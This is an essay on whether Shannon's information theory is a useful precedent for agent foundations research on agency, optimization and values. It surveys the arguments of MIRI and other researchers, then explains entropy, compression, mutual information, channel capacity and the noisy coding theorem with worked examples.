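# Shannon's information theory as a model for making agency, optimization and values precise

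## Deconfusion and the argument from Shannon

Information theory is the mathematical study of how far data can be compressed and how fast it can be sent over an unreliable line. Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, founded it with a 1948 paper in which he gave the everyday notion of information an exact measure and proved theorems about what communication systems can and cannot do. Researchers in other fields have since cited the paper as evidence that a vague notion can be made precise, with large practical gains. Some of them work in agent foundations, the search for exact general theories of agents, their goals and their reasoning, mostly to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe.

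Researchers in the field start from informal definitions. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve some goal. Optimization is a process that pushes the world towards the few outcomes that rank high by some standard and away from the many that rank low. Values are what an agent cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. These definitions are too imprecise for what researchers want, which is to be able to take a computer program and calculate whether it is an agent, how strongly it optimizes and what it values.

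The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, named its first research agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2014. Textbook models place an agent outside its world and connect the two by fixed input and output channels. A real agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, has no sharp boundary around it, and must also reason about itself. MIRI's researchers call this situation embedded agency and have spent much of their effort on formal models of it.

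### What deconfusion means

In a 2018 research update, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the purpose of such work as deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. At twenty, he could think about infinity coherently. He was no better a mathematician than they were, but deconfusion can be passed from one person to another, and he could learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

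Soares offers further precedents. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell compressed them into a few equations. Archimedes did useful early work on what became calculus. In a footnote, Soares adds Lagrange and Hamilton's reworking of Newton's mechanics, Cauchy's overhaul of analysis, the acceptance of complex numbers and the formal foundations of mathematics. He doesn't mention Shannon. Several of these precedents were slow, with some two thousand years separating Archimedes from calculus. Yet Soares also writes that haste is essential, since dangerous AI may arrive before the theory does. Anyone who wants a precedent for deconfusion that came fast and led to working machines has to look beyond these examples, and Shannon is the natural choice.

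Soares promises less than the comparison with Shannon suggests. He expects that a solution to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, will not be nearly as compact as Maxwell's equations. He admits that he would have to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining "optimization". He also does not judge a result by its practical uses. His main example is logical induction, a method that MIRI's researchers found for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. He writes that engineers do not use it and were never supposed to. It excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign such probabilities.

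Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, amended this idea in 2021 by proposing that one deconfuses a concept with an application in mind. The application may be as modest as satisfying curiosity, but it determines which version of a vague intuition is worth keeping, so the researcher no longer looks for the concept's essence. Shimi adds that anyone with some practice can produce a formal definition, but it is hard to argue that the definition captures the notion and that no rival follows equally well from the same argument.

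Others in the field put the application later. *Deconfusion*, an article on the wiki of Dovetail, a small research group, contrasts such research with work towards practical use, arguing that robust applications will need deeper deconfusion first. Shannon fits Shimi's account better. He wrote about communication systems that engineers were already building, so he could judge any definition by whether it helped to answer their questions. Agent foundations also has a purpose, safe AI, but that purpose is so broad that it rules out far fewer candidate definitions.

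### Who appeals to Shannon

Alex Altair, a researcher at Dovetail, makes the clearest appeal to Shannon in *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (2024), a written dialogue with a blogger who signs as Elizabeth. They discuss how a field acquires a paradigm, a shared framework that its members work within. Elizabeth takes a paradigm to be a single solution to problems that people had thought were separate, as when Newton's laws covered both the falling apple and the Moon's orbit. Altair doubts that agent foundations will get a paradigm by explaining or predicting data. He expects someone to publish a framework that readers will recognize as right and build on. He says this is largely what happened with Turing machines and Shannon's theory.

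According to Altair, mathematicians of the early twentieth century shared an intuitive sense of an "effective method" as a calculation that a person could carry out, and they proposed several formal definitions of it. Alan Turing then described an idealized machine that follows instructions step by step. His colleagues found the description compelling, and within a few years they had proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to his or narrower. Altair considers Shannon's case similar. Shannon derived his measure from intuitively satisfying axioms and proved theorems that were obviously useful to anyone building communication systems. In Altair's account, the paper immediately deconfused everyone who read it, without anyone having predicted a phenomenon.

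Readers' sense that a framework has cleared up their confusion is weak evidence on its own. Altair concedes this when he tells Elizabeth that people notoriously can feel deconfused while their beliefs make no sense. His two examples had further support, since independent attempts at a definition agreed with Turing's, and Shannon proved theorems using his. A framework for agency that readers merely found compelling would have neither kind of support, and when Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet, Altair said it was not. His claim that everyone understood Shannon immediately can be checked against the historical record of how the paper was received.

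The Turing example also bears on Shimi's amendment. In a later essay, *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter replied that Turing designed his machines to settle a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that their use to engineers came later. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If the commenter is right, Turing was working on an exact problem that was not an engineering problem, and that may be enough to satisfy the amendment.

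John Wentworth, also a researcher in the field, cites Shannon's mutual information as an example of what he calls a True Name, a mathematical definition that still holds when someone optimizes hard against it. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, copies Shannon's method, setting aside morality, market price and psychology as Shannon set aside the meaning of messages. He defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal. From axioms of diminishing returns, additivity and indifference to the unit of measurement, he derives the formula V = Σ kᵢ ln eᵢ, where eᵢ is the amount of the resource that the agent uses for purpose i and kᵢ is the weight of that purpose.

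Qian then proves what he calls a coding theorem of value. An agent repeatedly divides its budget among possible states of the world, as a bettor divides a stake among horses, and reinvests its winnings. If it sees a signal Y before it bets on the state X, its growth rate can rise by at most I(X;Y), the mutual information between the two, which measures how much information the signal gives about the state. The agent reaches this bound by betting in proportion to its updated probabilities. Qian acknowledges that this result generalizes one that John Kelly published in 1956. Earlier versions of the preprint also claimed, incorrectly, that the summed growth of several agents could not exceed the entropy of the world, H(X), which is the average number of bits needed to record its state. Outside reviewers found a counterexample in which two agents both see the state perfectly and bet separate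 budgets at fixed odds. Each grows at the rate H(X), so together they reach twice the claimed maximum. The corrected version applies the limit only to agents that pool their budgets and observations.

The error matters less than the fact that the weights kᵢ are inputs. The theorem limits how fast an agent can advance a goal it already has, but the theory doesn't determine what the goal is or how to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Qian says plainly that the world provides a target for beliefs but not for goals. He has an exact quantity and a tight bound, but one of the things he set aside at the start is the notion that troubled people when they asked about values.

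Shannon's work on chess is the basis for a separate argument, unrelated to information theory. In 1950 he published the first paper on computer chess, which described how to play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves, though no computer could have finished the search. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on a wiki for alignment researchers, uses this example to argue that solutions in principle come first. It argues that someone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what work the problem requires, and it asks the reader to imagine Edgar Allan Poe trying to write a chess program before he had the idea of a search tree. By this test, people are still confused about alignment, because nobody today can write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an impossibly large computer. MIRI chose its problems in a similar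 way, by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with abundant computing power and very simple goals.

A reader who commented on *MIRI's Approach*, the essay in which MIRI set out that question, disputed the method. The reader argued that unlimited computing power may make the problem harder, because an agent that can extrapolate the world far into the future faces an enormous branching set of possibilities, and defining what is good across all of them becomes almost impossible. Chess avoids this difficulty because its rules define winning. The 1950 paper is therefore good evidence that an impractical algorithm can clarify a task whose goal is already known, but it offers little help with defining the goal. The 1948 paper is the relevant precedent for that.

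### Four cases for the research

How such definitions would make AI safer is a separate matter, on which the field's defenders have often been unclear. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sorted their arguments into four cases. (The title uses another name for MIRI's agenda.)

- Incidental utility: the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whatever its rank among other lines of work. Wei Dai, for instance, has defended the study of decision theory as a way to foresee failures that flawed decision procedures would cause in AI systems.
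- Deconfusion: nobody can hope to align AI while radically confused about minds and agency, and being less confused would help even if no finished theory came of it. Soares and several of his colleagues at MIRI have argued in this way.
- Precise specification: the research will yield a theory of rationality exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI expects this to become possible.
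- Prediction: the theory will be exact enough to take any agent whatever, including one that came out of opaque machine learning, and foretell roughly how it will act. Wentworth has said that he works towards this. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for it.

The last two cases differ in how many AI systems the theory must cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how at least one AI system will act, while prediction requires a theory that lets them do this for every AI system.

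Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise to build on. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of reasoning, and imprecise if it can support at most one. In their example from economics, a precise theory would lead from individuals' preferences through markets and general equilibrium up to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory is more like an analogy, useful where it applies but unsafe to build on. Getting from a theory of rationality to a safe machine takes several levels of reasoning. If Shah is right, precise specification and prediction fail because they lack a precise theory, and deconfusion without one does not help enough.

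Another critic, Paul Christiano, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case there would be no precise theory of it to find. Daniel Dewey doubts that even an exact theory would help. He cites AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which describe an ideal agent and an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, and which do not seem to have been applicable to real systems. A defender could reply that the exhaustive search in Shannon's chess paper was equally unusable in 1950. Richard Ngo has argued that research on machine learning also reduces confusion. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly for fear that it would do more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

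Information theory is a precise theory in this sense. Engineers use Shannon's theorems to design the codes on which they build communication systems, and the theorems cover every source and channel of the kinds he modelled. The precedent therefore best supports the more ambitious cases, because it shows that an exact general theory can grow out of a notion that once looked hopelessly vague. It gives little support to someone who claims only incidental utility, or who expects deconfusion without a theory at the end. It doesn't by itself answer Christiano, because he and the theory's defenders disagree about whether reasoning has a clean mathematical core, as communication turned out to have.

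### Where the program stands

MIRI no longer puts this research first. In 2017 it began a second, engineering-heavy line of work, also aimed at deconfusion, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". The institute continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans. In 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, and that it sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed in time. Because that judgement is partly about how much time is left, the speed of Shannon's success matters as much to the comparison as its size.

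Work continues on a small scale. Dovetail describes its mission as foundational mathematics for understanding the nature of AI agents. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), which quotes this mission with approval, argues for relying on deduction because people could not learn by trial and error from a superintelligent system that had escaped their control. In his own 2025 essay, Altair explained that he runs no experiments, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and current models do not display the phenomenon. He reads mathematics and tries to formulate and prove theorems. After a little over three years, he had no theory ready to test against reality, and he thought he might need a few more years.

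Commenters on the essay argued about selection effects. One listed information theory among the triumphs of first-principles thinking, and another objected that nobody hears of the failures. One commenter, Cole Wyeth, cited experimental evidence, which he called very loose. He had predicted that language models would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training, and apparently they do.

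### The argument in five premises

None of these writers fully sets out the argument from Shannon to agent foundations. Its conclusion is that a search for exact definitions of agency, optimization and values has a good chance of succeeding and of being very useful. This conclusion requires five premises.

1. Information was a confused notion before Shannon. People used the word freely and had no satisfactory way to say how much of it a message carried.
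2. Shannon's definition removed the confusion, so that the credit belongs to his conceptual step and not only to the engineering that followed.
3. The payoff was large and quick. A payoff that took many decades would be poor comfort to people who expect dangerous AI within years.
4. Identifiable conditions explain the success. Without such conditions, Shannon's theory is one fortunate outcome among an unknown number of attempts to make vague notions exact.
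5. Agency, optimization and values share those conditions. The three notions may differ in this respect, and the argument can hold for one of them and fail for another.

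## What Shannon defined and proved

The first of the five premises, that information was a confused notion before Shannon, is only partly true. By 1928, engineers in the Bell System, the American telephone network, had a formula for the amount of information in a message, and it is still correct when all messages are equally likely. But they had no way to account for some messages being more likely than others, and no theory of how much random errors on a line must reduce the rate of reliable communication.

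### Measuring information before 1948

People shortened messages long before anyone could calculate how short a message could get. Cherry (1951), in *A History of the Theory of Information*, points to ancient scripts that left out vowels and to the shorthand that Tyro, a freed slave, invented around 63 BC to take down Cicero's speeches. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, mentions the telegraph code, in which a single dot stands for E, the most common letter in English, and rare letters such as Q and Z have longer signals. He also mentions commercial codes that replaced common phrases with groups of four or five letters.

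Harry Nyquist, a Bell engineer, made a start in 1924 with a formula for the speed at which a telegraph sends "intelligence", by which he meant letters and figures. According to *From Intelligence to Information*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, the formula was W = k log m, where m is the number of different current values the system can send and k is how many it sends each second. He didn't pursue the idea further. According to Monoskop's annotated bibliography, *Information theory*, he also found that a line can carry at most two independent pulses a second for each hertz of bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies it passes.

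His colleague Ralph Hartley wanted one measure for telegraph, telephone and television. He presented it at a congress on Lake Como in 1927 and published it as *Transmission of Information* (1928). Hartley called information, as commonly used, "a very elastic term" (quoted on Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* page). He gave the term a fixed meaning by relying on physical considerations and leaving out psychological ones. In his account, a message is a series of selections, each of which eliminates alternatives. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word eliminates other fruit and the last eliminates other colours.

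Hartley's derivation, transcribed online as *Quantitative Expression for Information* (2010), begins by counting. A sender who makes n selections from an alphabet of s symbols can produce sⁿ different sequences. That number is a poor measure by itself, because it grows exponentially with n, while a telegraph line carries the second ten-word message as easily as the first. Hartley therefore required the amount of information to be proportional to the number of selections, so that H = Kn, where K depends on the alphabet. He also required two systems to carry equal amounts whenever they offer equal numbers of possible sequences. Only a K proportional to log s satisfies both requirements, which gives

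H = n log s.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of information is the bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In the Baudot telegraph, each character consists of five pulses, each with two possible values, so there are 2⁵ = 32 characters and each character carries five bits.

Hartley's formula depends only on the length of the message and the size of the alphabet. Quanta Magazine's *How Shannon Entropy Imposes Fundamental Limits on Communication* gives the example of weather stations in San Diego and St. Louis that each send a seven-day forecast. If each day is either sunny or not, Hartley's formula assigns seven bits to each forecast. But San Diego is almost always sunny, so someone asking yes-or-no questions can often learn its whole forecast by asking whether all seven days are sunny. For St. Louis, they have to ask about the days almost one at a time.

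Shannon presented Hartley's logarithm as the natural measure when all choices are equally likely. *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* (2024) objects that Hartley's article never uses the word "probability" and that his derivation needs no assumption about it. As a point of history, the objection is fair. Hartley knew that some letters are more common than others, and he discussed telegraph codes that exploit the difference, but he did not include letter frequencies in his measure. He treated them as a restriction on the operator, who must not choose the long characters too often if the message is to stay within its allotted length.

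Hartley also left out errors, because he assumed that the receiver can tell the symbols apart. In practice noise, meaning random disturbance on the line, sometimes turns one symbol into another. A sender can repeat the message so that the receiver can compare the copies. Shannon wrote that one would therefore expect to need endless repetition to bring the error probability close to zero, which would also bring the transmission rate close to zero. He added, "This is by no means true." His remark is evidence that people expected this tradeoff, but he was the one who disproved it, and he names nobody who believed in it. The remark covers only the rate, but the same reasoning applies to power, because a receiver who judges each symbol separately can make errors ever rarer only if the signal grows ever stronger.

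### Entropy

Shannon considered an engineer who must build a communication system before knowing what people will send over it. The engineer needs to know which messages are possible and how often each occurs, but Shannon treated their meaning as irrelevant to the task. He modeled the source of the messages as a random process that emits symbols one at a time, with known probabilities that may depend on earlier symbols.

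Shannon tested how well a random process could imitate English prose, which isn't random. He opened a book at random and copied a letter. Then he turned to another page, read until he found the same letter, copied the letter after it, and so on. The result had letter pairs typical of English but few real words. When he did the same with whole words, the output included "frontal attack on an English writer that the character of this point". He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process would represent a real source satisfactorily.

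For a source whose symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and don't depend on each other, Shannon defined the entropy as

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A symbol with probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, so one that comes up half the time contributes one bit and one that comes up an eighth of the time contributes three. Entropy is the average of these amounts. It is zero when one symbol is certain, and its maximum is Hartley's log s, when all s symbols are equally likely.

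Shannon's own example is a source with four letters, A, B, C and D, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Hartley's formula gives two bits per letter. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, and a simple code achieves it:

| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream of digits without spaces. Each digit answers a yes-or-no question, first whether the letter is A, then whether it is B, then whether it is C. A letter takes 1.75 questions on average, so 1,000 letters take about 1,750 digits instead of 2,000.

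The average number of questions equals the entropy here only because every probability is a power of one half. With 26 equally likely letters, the entropy is log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, but identifying one letter at a time takes at least 4.77 questions on average. A sender can get closer to the entropy by encoding letters in blocks, and Shannon's compression theorem relies on very long blocks.

When the symbols depend on each other, as in English, the formula applies to the probabilities of each symbol given those before it, and the entropy is lower. Shannon estimated that the structure of the language determines roughly half of what people write, counting only regularities within about eight letters. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If the person succeeds with half the letters missing, more than half the text was redundant. He also noted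 that any grid of letters would be a valid crossword in a language with no redundancy, and that too much redundancy would make large crosswords impossible.

Entropy depends on how one models the source. A machine that computes the digits of π produces no information in Shannon's sense, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute them too. An engineer who ignores this and builds a line for arbitrary digits needs about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) per digit.

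In a recollection quoted in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), Shannon said he had thought of calling the quantity "information", but found the word overused and settled on "uncertainty". The mathematician John von Neumann then suggested "entropy", partly because nobody knows what entropy really is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate. Physicists already used a formula of the same form in statistical mechanics.

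### Typical sequences and compression

An average over single letters would be of limited use to engineers if actual messages strayed far from it. Shannon showed that long messages hardly stray at all. Take 1,000 letters from his four-letter source. By the law of large numbers, the message will contain about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Any particular message with exactly this make-up has the probability

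(1/2)^500 × (1/4)^250 × (1/8)^250 = 2^−1750.

Messages with roughly this make-up are called typical sequences. Together they account for nearly all the probability, and each has a probability of about 2^−1750, so there are about 2^1750 of them. There are 4^1000 = 2^2000 possible messages in all. The source will therefore almost certainly produce a message from a set that contains only about one in 2^250 of the possible messages.

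The most probable message, a run of 1,000 As, is not typical. Because it is only one message, with a probability of 2^−1000, the source will practically never emit it. The figure of 1,750 bits is approximate. About 95% of the 1,000-letter messages the source emits have probabilities between 2^−1800 and 2^−1700, or 1.70 to 1.80 bits per letter. For messages of a million letters, the range is 1.748 to 1.752 bits per letter.

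Shannon proved the general statement for ergodic sources, which are roughly those where every long stretch of output shows the same statistics. If such a source has entropy H per symbol, then for large N there are about 2^(NH) typical sequences of N symbols, each with a probability of about 2^(−NH). The number of sequences needed to cover 50% of the probability grows at the same rate as the number needed to cover 99%, so the growth rate doesn't depend on which of these fractions counts as "nearly all".

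The source coding theorem, which gives the limit on how far data can be compressed, follows from counting the typical sequences. The encoder assigns each typical sequence its own binary number, which has about 1,750 digits for the example source. It assigns longer numbers to the remaining sequences, with a marker in front so that the receiver can recognize them. These sequences are so rare that their extra length barely affects the average. As N grows, the average length falls as close to H bits per symbol as one likes.

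No code can do better. If the sender used only 1.5 bits per letter, there would be about 2^1500 strings of digits for 2^1750 typical messages, or one string for every 2^250 messages. Nearly every message would share its string with others, so the receiver could not tell which one the sender meant. Shannon stated the result for a noiseless line that carries C bits a second. The sender can transmit the source's output at any rate below C/H symbols a second, but at no rate above it.

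Shannon gave another proof that leads directly to a code. He listed all blocks of N symbols in order of decreasing probability and, for each block, added up the probabilities of the blocks ahead of it. The block's codeword is the first m digits of this sum written as a binary fraction, where m is log₂(1/p) rounded up to a whole number and p is the block's probability. Rounding up adds less than one digit per block, so for a source of independent symbols the code uses at most 1/N of a bit per symbol more than the entropy, which is 0.01 bits for blocks of 100 symbols. The code introduces a delay, because the sender has to wait for the whole block before encoding it. Robert Fano independently found substantially the same method.

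### Mutual information and capacity

Noise makes it harder to measure how much information a line carries. Shannon considered a line that transmits 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gets one in 100 wrong. This line carries less than the 990 bits a second left after subtracting the ten errors. He showed why subtraction fails with a line so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the digits would still be right by chance, so subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

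Subtracting the errors gives the wrong rate because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty instead. If X is what the sender transmits and Y is what the receiver gets, the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which Shannon called the equivocation, is the average uncertainty about X once Y is known. With one error in 100, the equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line conveys 1,000 − 81 = 919 bits a second. On the useless line, it is a full bit per digit, so the line conveys nothing.

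He backed this choice with a theorem about an observer who sees both ends of the line and sends corrections to the receiver over a second, error-free line. If the second line can carry H(X|Y) bits for each digit, a suitable code lets the receiver correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. If it can carry less, no code can do this. The equivocation is therefore exactly the amount of information the receiver is missing.

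Mutual information is what remains after the subtraction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The two expressions are always equal, so Y gives as much information about X as X gives about Y. This amount is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), the sum of the separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair, so it is the number of bits that the input and output have in common.

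Mutual information depends partly on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined the channel capacity C as the largest value of I(X;Y) over all choices of these frequencies. The best frequencies can be unequal. In one of his examples, noise never affects the first of three symbols but may change the second into the third or the third into the second. To get the highest rate, the sender should then use the first symbol more often than either of the others. If noise makes the second and third symbols indistinguishable, the sender should use the first symbol half the time, and the capacity is one bit.

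If a line flips each binary digit with probability f, using 0 and 1 equally often is best, and the capacity per digit is one bit minus the entropy of whether a digit is flipped. If f is 11%, this entropy is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5 bits, so the capacity is about half a bit per transmitted digit.

### The coding theorem for a noisy line

Repetition on this line behaves as the old expectation would have it. The sender transmits each bit an odd number of times, and the receiver takes the majority:

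| Copies of each bit | Rate (message bits per transmitted digit) | Message bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 1/25 | about 1 in 2 million |

Each reduction in errors slows transmission, and errors vanish only as the rate falls to zero. Shannon proved that a sender can avoid this tradeoff. At any fixed rate below 0.5, some code makes errors on this line as rare as desired, but no code can do this at a rate above 0.5.

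In his proof, Shannon showed that codes chosen at random perform well on average, but he didn't construct a good code. Suppose the sender wants to transmit 4,000 message bits in 10,000 digits, a rate of 0.4.

1. For each of the 2^4000 possible messages, toss a coin 10,000 times and write down the results as that message's codeword. The sender and the receiver both keep the full list.
2. The sender transmits the codeword for the message. Noise flips about 1,100 of its 10,000 digits. The chance that it flips more than 1,400 is less than one in 10^18.
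3. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 1,400 places. The right codeword is almost certain to meet this test, so the main danger is that a wrong one meets it too.
4. Fewer than 2^5843 strings lie within 1,400 places of the received string, out of 2^10000 strings in all. Coin tosses that had nothing to do with the received string produced each wrong codeword. The chance that a given wrong codeword lies in this neighbourhood is therefore below 2^−4157.
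5. There are fewer than 2^4000 wrong codewords. The chance that any of them lies in the neighbourhood is below 2^4000 × 2^−4157 = 2^−157.

The receiver therefore fails on fewer than one in 10^18 messages, averaged over all possible lists of codewords. At least one list must do as well as the average, and the sender can use that one. Shannon added that almost all the lists are nearly ideal. Repeating each bit three times sends information at a lower rate than this code and still leaves one bit in 30 wrong.

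Reliable transmission below the capacity C is possible because a received string has far fewer plausible causes than there are possible inputs. In Shannon's general version, a long transmission of n symbols has about 2^(nH(X)) typical inputs, of which about 2^(nH(X|Y)) are plausible causes of any given output. A random codeword other than the one sent falls among these plausible causes with probability about 2^(−nI(X;Y)). If the code has 2^(nR) codewords and the sender uses the inputs in the best proportions, the expected number of wrong codewords among the plausible causes is about 2^(n(R − C)). This number shrinks towards zero as n grows whenever the rate R is below C. Rates closer to capacity require longer blocks to keep errors equally rare.

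The converse, that no code can send reliably at a rate above the capacity, can be pictured similarly. On the line with 11% errors, the noise turns each codeword of 10,000 digits into one of about 2^5000 likely strings. The receiver can tell two codewords apart only if their likely strings hardly overlap. There are 2^10000 strings in total, so there is room for about 2^5000 codewords, a rate of 0.5. Shannon's own proof is algebraic. Since H(X) − H(X|Y) can never exceed C, a sender who transmits at the rate C + a leaves the receiver with an uncertainty of at least a. At a rate of 0.6 on this line, the uncertainty is at least 0.1 bits per transmitted digit, which implies that at least 2.5% of the message bits will be wrong.

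He also showed that the limit doesn't depend on how many failures the user will accept. For long blocks, the highest rate is the same C whether the receiver may misread 1% of messages or 50%. Each line therefore has a single capacity, whereas the rate achieved by repetition depends on the tolerated error.

The old expectation was correct for repetition codes but not for all codes. Longer blocks can improve reliability at a fixed rate, though they add delay and computation. Shannon did not know how to make the computation practical. A list of 2^4000 codewords would not fit in any conceivable memory, and he acknowledged that following the method of the proof was generally impractical. Apart from trivial and limiting cases, nobody had explicitly described a series of codes that approach the ideal. He suspected that this was related to the difficulty of constructing a good imitation of a random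 sequence. Practical codes that come close to capacity and fully rigorous proofs of the theorem came later.

Shannon gave one explicit example of a code that reaches capacity, which he credited to Richard Hamming. Suppose noise affects digits in blocks of seven and either leaves a block intact or flips exactly one digit, with all eight outcomes equally likely. Identifying the outcome takes three bits, so the capacity is (7 − 3)/7 = 4/7 bits per digit. Hamming's code matches this rate by putting four message digits and three check digits in each block. Each check digit makes the sum of a different group of four digits even. The receiver recomputes the three sums, writing 0 for even and 1 for odd. The results form a binary number that gives the position of the flipped digit, or zero if there was none, so the receiver can correct every error this noise causes. Shannon called the example somewhat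 unrealistic.

### Signals that vary continuously

A voice on a telephone line is a smoothly varying voltage and not a string of digits. Shannon reduced this case to numbers by using the fact that 2W samples a second completely determine a signal that contains no frequencies above W hertz. He then asked how much a line with bandwidth W can carry when the average power of the signal is S and the line adds random noise of average power N, spread evenly over the frequencies. The answer is

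C = W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second,

a formula that several others found at about the same time.

A signal that lasts T seconds corresponds to 2WT numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 2WT-dimensional space. Noise moves the point by a distance proportional to √N, so the received signal lies in a small sphere around the transmitted one. Received signals have average power S + N, so they all lie in a large sphere with radius proportional to √(S + N). The ratio of the two volumes, ((S + N)/N)^(WT), is roughly the number of signals the sender can use without confusion. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the capacity formula, W log((S + N)/N). Shannon derived it by subtracting the entropy of the noise from that of the received signal. The signal with the greatest entropy for a given power is indistinguishable from random noise, so an ideal transmission would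 sound like static.

A telephone conversation needs a band of about 3,000 hertz, from 200 to 3,200. If the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise (30 decibels), the channel's capacity C is 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 30,000 bits a second.

According to the formula, doubling the power on this line adds only about 3,000 bits a second. To send 20,000 bits a second, the signal has to be slightly more than 100 times as powerful as the noise, whether the user can tolerate one error in a thousand bits or one in a billion. Reaching the lower error rate takes longer blocks but no extra power.

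### The axioms and what they justify

Shannon also showed that his formula for entropy follows from three requirements on any measure of choice or uncertainty:

- The measure changes continuously with the probabilities.
- When all outcomes are equally likely, it increases with their number.
- If someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the original measure equals the weighted sum of the measures of the parts.

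The last requirement implies that the measure for sᵐ equally likely outcomes is m times the measure for s, because choosing among sᵐ outcomes amounts to making m successive choices among s outcomes. Since the measure also grows with the number of outcomes, it must be proportional to the logarithm of that number.

Unequal probabilities follow from a trick that *On the Computation of the Shannon Capacity of a Discrete Channel* (2017) sets out in modern notation. Take outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and imagine six equally likely tickets, of which three bear the first outcome, two the second and one the third. Drawing a ticket involves log₂ 6 bits of choice. One can also learn the outcome first and then which of its tickets it was, so

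log₂ 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2.

This gives H = 1.46 bits, the same as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The method works whenever the probabilities are fractions, and continuity extends it to all other probabilities. This determines the formula except for the choice of unit. *Entropy and Diversity* presents the closely related result that entropy is essentially the only quantity that satisfies the chain rule, a formula for the entropy of a choice made in stages.

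This result partly answers Shimi's worry that the same argument may support rival definitions equally well. Anyone who accepts the three requirements has to accept Shannon's formula. Yet Shannon wrote that neither the theorem nor its assumptions were necessary to his theory. They gave his definitions some plausibility, but he wrote that the "real justification of these definitions" would "reside in their implications."

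A rival measure shows why he was right. Collision entropy is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that two letters drawn independently from a source are the same. It is zero when the outcome is certain, equals Hartley's logarithm when all outcomes are equally likely, and adds up over independent choices. It breaks only the rule about successive choices, and someone who found simple addition more natural than weighted sums might well prefer it. For the four-letter source, Hartley's measure gives 2 bits, Shannon's 1.75 and collision entropy 1.54. Intuition alone does not settle which of these is the amount of information in a letter. But the source coding theorem proves that codes for this source can average 1.75 binary digits per letter and cannot average 1.54.

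A quantity has operational meaning when a theorem shows that it is the exact answer to a practical question, such as how many digits a code needs. The axioms do not give entropy this kind of meaning, because they only restate what people expect of a measure of uncertainty. A reader who does not share those expectations has no reason to accept the formula derived from them. An engineer can count the digits a code uses without ever having thought about how uncertainty should combine.

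Shannon extended entropy to continuous signals by replacing the sum with an integral, but the new quantity loses some of the old one's properties. It can be negative, and it depends on the units. Measuring the same voltage in millivolts instead of volts adds about ten bits. Mutual information and capacity, the quantities in the coding theorems, are differences between two such entropies, so the change of units cancels out. The extended entropy alone is not an absolute measure of uncertainty, but Shannon considered it just as important as the discrete entropy because he could calculate rates and capacities from it.

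Altair gives part of the credit to Shannon's axioms, but these apply only to entropy. Shannon offered no axioms for capacity. He defined it as a maximum, conceded that assigning a definite capacity to a noisy channel might seem surprising, and called the coding theorem the main justification for the definition.

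## What the definition of information leaves out

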